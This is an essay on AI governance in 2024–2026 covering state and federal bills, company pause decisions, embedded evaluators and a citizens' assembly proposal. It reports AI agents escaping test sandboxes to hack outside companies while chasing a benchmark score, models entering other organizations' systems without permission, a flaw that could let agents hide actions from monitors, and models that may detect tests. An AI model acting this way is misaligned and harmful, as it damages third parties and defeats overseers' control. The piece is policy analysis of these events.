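In a May 2024 report, Schumer's working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI. This was an annual figure according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026), but a three-year total according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite bipartisan support.

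Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the closed meetings contributed, because voters never learned enough about the proposals to demand them. This is hard to establish, since Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law after years of public hearings. Their objection to the secrecy is stronger as an argument about consent. Residents of Cambridge could hear scientists on both sides and judge them in 1976, but the public could not listen in 2023 when senators heard claims about a technology that might endanger everyone.

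### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* describes several requirements that developers would have had to meet before training began, including being able to shut the model down completely and promptly. Developers would also have had to write a safety plan and test the model. The final text prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General could have sued developers.

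The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Brice (2024) explains in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry lobbied hard against it, partly because, with no federal law, it would have become a de facto national standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, but the bill's 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly fell short of that.

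Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it selected models by their size and cost. In his veto message, which The Hill quotes, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also feared it would hold back useful innovation.

He was right that cost is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on biological data might help an attacker more than a large general one, and later open-weight models came close to much more expensive closed ones within months. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. The largest models also tend to gain new abilities first, so a law limited to them would have applied when the danger first appeared.

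### The state laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom promised to work with legislators, academics and technology experts on rules better grounded in evidence, as Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) reports. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. According to a summary from the California Governor's Office (2025), the law also lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, protects whistleblowers, and allows the Attorney General to seek civil penalties for violations. A state department must recommend updates to the law each year.

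New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. California's legislature had also voted for a condition on release that its governor prevented from becoming law.

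On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with California law. The Assembly had passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

The bill changed a great deal between versions. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version in which certification might have protected a developer from civil lawsuits. A California Assembly analysis examines a later version, which would have created a state commission to write the safety standards. Who writes those standards matters more than the register, because an audit is only as good as the standards it applies.

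Utah also considered a disclosure law. HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state Senate in 2026.

| Bill | Outcome | Disclosure | Audits | Liability and penalties | Permission to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Yes | Yes, yearly | Attorney General could sue | No licence, but conditions before training and release |
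| California SB 53 | Signed, 2025 | Yes | No | Penalties for breaking the disclosure rules | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, 2025 | Yes | No | Penalties for breaking the disclosure rules | No |
| Utah HB 286 | Died, 2026 | Yes | No | Whistleblowers could sue | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed, 2026 | No | Rules for outside assessors | Possible protection for developers in an early version | No |

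Disclosure can help the public decide later, because people cannot debate a danger they have never heard of. It would also make it harder for a company to reword a threshold without anyone noticing. But a developer could still go ahead after publishing an honest account of a serious risk.

The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, demand measures to reduce a serious risk, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. An elected parliament and national governments adopted the law, but appointed officials enforce it. A company can still train a model without the Commission's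 approval, and withdrawing an open-weight model from the market would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

### Washington against the states

While the states passed laws, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried to override, or "preempt", them. A federal statute can do this, but none of the attempts has produced one so far.

Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium on them in a large budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republican lawmakers tried again with similar language that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

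President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws already conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that neither the President nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

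Pressure can stop or weaken state laws even without that power. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, an AI bill, and considered it unfixable. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it then failed in the Senate. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, as was the president. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so the dispute does not seem to have hurt him with Republican voters. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued, but before any court had ruled.

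Proposals in Congress became narrower. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Some 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from adding new duties for those developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the subjects of the laws in California and New York.

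In November, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, so that federal law would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. If the federal rules were too weak to guard against a possible black ball, a single large state could still demand more, whereas a ceiling would bind all 50 states to the mistake.

### The case for light regulation

The Computer and Communications Industry Association is the main trade group against state rules. Its head, Matt Schruers, says that companies need one consistent standard and that preemption is not an aim in itself. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he gave the example of laws that make a service check its users' ages but restrict the personal data it could use to do so. He argued that small firms bear the heaviest costs of such conflicts and may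 withdraw from some states.

The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about 600 billion dollars through 2035. Almost all of this, 561 billion, is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption it expects. The association chose the adoption assumptions, so the estimate mainly shows how much the industry thinks is at stake.

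The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) argues that because companies develop models for the whole country, a safety law from Sacramento or Albany can in effect govern people in Texas who never voted for it. The essay also warns that rules written now may prevent benefits that nobody can yet imagine. It accepts that towns may refuse data centres, since those decisions mostly affect the people who make them.

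Trump made the case more bluntly in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and would encourage superintelligence. Others add that if America slows down, China will take the lead.

The argument about fairness between states is good, but it supports any national law, including a strict one. Even Fiefia, who defends state legislation on children's safety and fraud, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and he complains that it has not. The argument about unknown benefits is weaker for a possible black ball than for ordinary products.

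### Money, expertise and time

AI companies and their investors have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as an early target. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

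Such spending does not guarantee success. Nazzaro and Frazin write in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters rejected industry-backed candidates in November 2026, though they mention this only in passing, and data centres were a large part of those campaigns. But a campaign against one legislator may discourage others from sponsoring a similar bill, and election results would not show that effect.

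Legislators also depend on outsiders for technical knowledge. Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In March 2023 Hickok told a House committee that the government lacked the expertise to manage the consequences of AI. This shortage helps explain why Schumer turned to company executives, who knew the technology well but had an interest in the outcome. It also hinders enforcement, since a state needs people who can tell whether a published safety plan is any good.

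Legislation is also slow. SB 813 took more than 18 months from its introduction in February 2025 to Newsom's signature. Anthropic released three versions of its strongest model between June and November 2026, and at that rate it would release about seven more in the time a similar bill took to become law. The RAISE Act takes effect a year after it was signed, which is longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones in cybersecurity.

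Legislatures can respond faster if they settle the goals in advance and let an agency adjust the technical rules. California's annual review is a cautious step in this direction, but the department can only recommend changes, and any that need legislation must go through the legislature again.

### What polls can show

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The buy-in condition would give the public a say in whether to build superintelligence at all, which none of the company consultations did. But the statement does not specify how to measure buy-in or whether one country's support would be enough.

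Opinion polls are the obvious candidate. The institute published one with the statement, and several others have appeared since. The questions below are shortened.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% chose "never" or "not until it is proven safe and controllable" |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
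| Demand Progress, December 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Would you be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who voted to stop states regulating AI? | Yes: 61% of Democrats, 68% of independents |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | US adults | Are you more concerned or more excited about the increased use of AI in daily life? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |

The first and third polls came from advocacy groups with an interest in the answers. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports the third poll. The trend in Pew's surveys is better evidence of growing unease, since the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited was only 37 per cent in 2021.

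Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* also shows that a large majority may settle little. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent of respondents chose the technology industry, 26 per cent the states, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the President. Voters who want Congress to enforce caution and voters who trust the companies to be careful can both belong to that majority, but they want very different laws.

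A poll records what people think before they have heard the evidence or each other's reasons. It also lets them support caution without saying what they would give up for it. Nobody in the Fox poll had to decide whether a year's delay was worth the lives that a new medicine might have saved. People might become less cautious after considering that tradeoff, or more cautious after learning about the limits of safety tests. They may also soon change their answers, as OpenAI's grant teams found.

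Polls can still show legislators that they are ignoring a widespread concern. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that Americans want action on AI but disagree about what should come first and who should do it. He recommends using citizens' assemblies and similar panels to find out what people prefer, and points to early examples in Snohomish, Washington, and in Utah. He is not a neutral judge of such forums, because he previously worked on Meta's. None of these bodies can pass a law, but they could give legislators more informed opinions than polls do.

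### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Many commentators relied on this 56 per cent total when they said that more than half of voters had treated AI as a crucial or major factor.

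CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that more than half of voters considered AI data centres a major factor. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the research firm SSRS conducted one large poll for a number of news outlets (NPR, *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms*, 2026). SSRS also conducted CNN's exit polls a year earlier, and Edwards-Levy's *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* (2025) advised readers to treat such results as estimates, especially before pollsters adjust them to the final count.

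The wording of the question matters more here than sampling error. A voter can call five different issues "major", and this question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills. When pollsters asked for the single most important issue, few voters chose AI. In an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, fewer than 1 per cent of voters named AI and data centres, according to the Cato Institute. In a Gallup poll, the subject came tenth out of eleven. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most voters in the AP's survey of about 80,000 considered the economy or the state of democracy the top issue.

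The local votes on data centres were clearer. Voters favoured restrictions in 46 of 47 ballot measures, and 76 per cent of those in the exit poll opposed a new data centre in their own community. But 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The results show that people will vote against AI's physical infrastructure when they get the chance, but superintelligence was not on the ballot, so the votes do not measure opinion about it.

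### What the new majority can do

Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, by 38 votes to 12. His opponent, Chris Van Hollen, had promised to pursue a basic AI safety law within 100 days. Schumer's office says he is preparing an "ambitious AI agenda" with the incoming committee chairs. The vote was secret and concerned much more than AI, so it is weak evidence of which approach to AI senators prefer. Schumer has not said whether he supports the joint committee on AI that Van Hollen wanted.

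*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so even a united party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (Smith and Worcester, 2026) reports that Schumer mentioned reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. But reconciliation is for budget measures, so a safety standard for AI models would probably not qualify, and Trump could still veto the bill.

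Some bipartisan cooperation is possible. Republican senator Ted Cruz said he hoped both parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. However, the best-known bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, may lose its Republican sponsor. Trahan has been reworking it to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

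From January, committee chairs from the new Democratic majority can hold public hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) notes that House Democrats have already asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. Public testimony about such incidents could give voters much of the information withheld at the 2023 forums. According to the same article, the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will probably remain the standard that companies must meet for now.

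### Bills and calls for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy such systems. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

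The sponsors have defined superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might include models already on sale. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition that requires a system to exceed human abilities in most domains. Both texts also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity. This clause is closer to the idea of a black ball, but it is harder to enforce because nobody can safely test for that ability and a model might detect the test.

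Unlike the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the bill sets no condition for lifting the ban. A later Congress could still repeal the "permanent" ban by an ordinary majority, without scientific consensus or public deliberation. The bill also makes it American policy to seek agreements abroad against superintelligence, which answers part of the objection about less careful rivals.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass. After the elections, Sanders called on the new majority to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded the same and said it could not wait until 2027. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January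 will lapse, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

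## What AI companies decided for themselves in 2026

No American law required a frontier developer to stop training a dangerous model in 2026. OpenAI nevertheless twice paused some or all training of its latest models, and Anthropic suspended part of its training and later postponed its next model. Each company decided for itself what counted as a reason to stop and when it was safe to continue. Outsiders often learned of these decisions and the incidents behind them weeks or months later.

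### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to introduce safeguards matched to each level of ability its models reached. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. California's governor later vetoed a bill that set a similar condition on building models.

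Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are not binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. Second, the company had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly and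 turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND considers the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

These are good reasons to want a rule for the whole industry, but weaker reasons to give up the pledge, which was meant for exactly this situation, a lack of adequate safeguards. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. In its announcement, it did not discuss keeping the pledge and stopping if the safeguards were out of reach. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

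The pledge had also been weaker than it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, as its employee Holden Karnofsky points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In earlier versions, the company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

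### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

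Other companies had similar accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed the first three at the end of July, although the tests dated back to April. Meta also reported that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

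Public authorities could be slow to hear about such incidents too. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June, but the government received a report about it only in September. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

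Such delays mean that the public, and sometimes the victims, depend on the developer to notice unauthorized activity. New York's 72-hour reporting rule, which takes effect in January, will not remove that dependence. The delays do not prove that anyone hid the incidents, since a company has to notice the activity before it can report it.

None of these incidents came close to devastating civilization. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would still be less than 1 per cent of annual world GDP, far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if models become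 more powerful without better safeguards.

### OpenAI stops twice

By the end of July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the attack forced the company to pause training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes a narrower pause. For two weeks, it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

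Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had also halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer.

OpenAI's second pause was broader but shorter. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet", according to company findings quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October,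 11 days after the pause began.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

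OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. This is better evidence of restraint than a short pause in training, because the company gave up a product it was about to sell. But the public learned of the decision from a newspaper rather than from a public body with a right to the test results.

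### Employees and executives call for a slower pace

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

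That modest request made it easier for companies to agree. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company was already pausing some of its own training around then.

In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He argues that researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or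 two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's case for a late pause.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives outside experts continuous access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it raises legal difficulties.
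3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

"Democratic" in the second step describes the countries where the developers are based and does not mean that citizens would choose the limits. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. But how people use a technology is a narrower question than whether a company should build it, and none of the three steps includes a public vote or an assembly.

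Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a product would do little to reduce the danger from a misaligned model inside the company or rivals' fear of falling behind in research.

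The executives also had commercial reasons to look careful. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a stock market listing and that xAI had raised 20 billion dollars to expand. The executives may have partly wanted good publicity, but that does not weaken the evidence about the July attack.

### Zuckerberg, Trump and the accord

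Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model for safety and security reasons. A common limit might be unnecessary if every developer judged its models as carefully as he says Meta did, but the unilateralist's curse is a reason not to count on that. When developers decide separately, a single one that underestimates the risk can release a dangerous model.

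President Trump rejected a slowdown on different grounds. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that Chinese critics called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's technology. They had some basis for this, since Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. His third step therefore calls for cooperation from a government he is also trying to keep behind.

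On 29 September, Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. They should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems.

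The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and much of how it is tested. The accord says it may make sense to turn the measures into law later.

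### Evaluators inside the company

Two weeks after the accord, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside organization, company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

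The right to publish matters as much as access. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could say, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

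Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings on the subject closest to Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights.

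The writer SE Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that such a scheme would not work because METR is too small and too close to the industry, and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October terms address part of this criticism, since a reviewer who can publish against the company's wishes is a real source of information. They do not address the point about authority, because METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous but cannot stop Anthropic from training it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor's power comes from the state.

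METR and Redwood found weaknesses during their pilot review with OpenAI, so the review was useful, but a single review is less than the continuous access that Altman promised.

### Anthropic postpones its next model

On 30 November, Anthropic announced the longest delay of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants it to slow down. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company had moved the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, from November to January so that it had time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

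The six-week delay could lose Anthropic half its lead over its nearest American rival, if that lead is three months. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. But smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei had said that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only 6 to 12 per cent of that time.

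Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). Anthropic's three strongest models of 2026 came out about two and a half months apart, so the rule would cover roughly a fifth of the time between such releases. Researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage over it.

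The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind these measures. Anthropic hopes to lead the field and draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety, but Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Thezvi believes the safety standards at the top are still far too low, in which case the competition could do more harm than good.

### Who could say no?

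The table lists the main decisions that became public.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided | Rule applied | Outside say | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Drop the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Its own policy, which it can revise | None reported | Same day |
| July to August | Pause some training for two weeks and delay a large run | OpenAI | Response to the July attack | None reported | In part by 30 July, in detail on 18 August |
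| Summer | Pause riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | Its own judgement of the risk | None reported | 31 August |
| 20 September | Pause training of the most capable models | OpenAI | Response to a model's internet access | None reported | By 25 September |
| September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Internal safety tests | None reported | 28 September, by the press |
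| 1 October | Resume training | OpenAI | Its own judgement that the repairs were sufficient | Earlier review by METR and Redwood, who had not verified the repairs | 23 October |
| November | Delay pretraining until at least January | Anthropic | A higher internal standard for security and alignment | None reported | 30 November |

These events may show that companies can stop when danger is evident, even in a race. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a product. But OpenAI paused training both times after agents had escaped, which would be too late with a black ball. Anthropic's November delay is more encouraging because the company acted before anything had gone wrong.

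The list also leaves out most decisions to continue, because companies rarely announce that they considered stopping and chose not to. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of warnings led to a pause.

The other reading, for which the evidence is much stronger, is that a pause is not public control if the company that started it can end it alone. In Cambridge in 1976, the city council, not Harvard, had the power to end the moratorium on Harvard's laboratories. OpenAI ended its pause by its own standards, and the public found out three weeks later. Every decision in the table belongs at L0 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale of democratic control, which means that the authority decides alone. Embedded evaluators usefully inform outsiders, but they do not move any of these decisions to a higher level.

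Amodei accepts much of this. In his November essay, he argues that only a law can make all developers comply. The law he proposes would require a risk assessment before each new model is trained, and would let a regulator ban the release of any model that proved too dangerous. No such law exists yet, so Anthropic itself will judge in January whether its security is good enough to begin training. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if its security falls short.

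## A proposal for a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

The law that Amodei wants would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, proposes a way to slow down both. It was published in September, eleven days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and is now its cyber ambassador. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They think rivals will slow down only if someone trusted by all of them can confirm that the others are slowing down too.

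### Why they call the race a stag hunt

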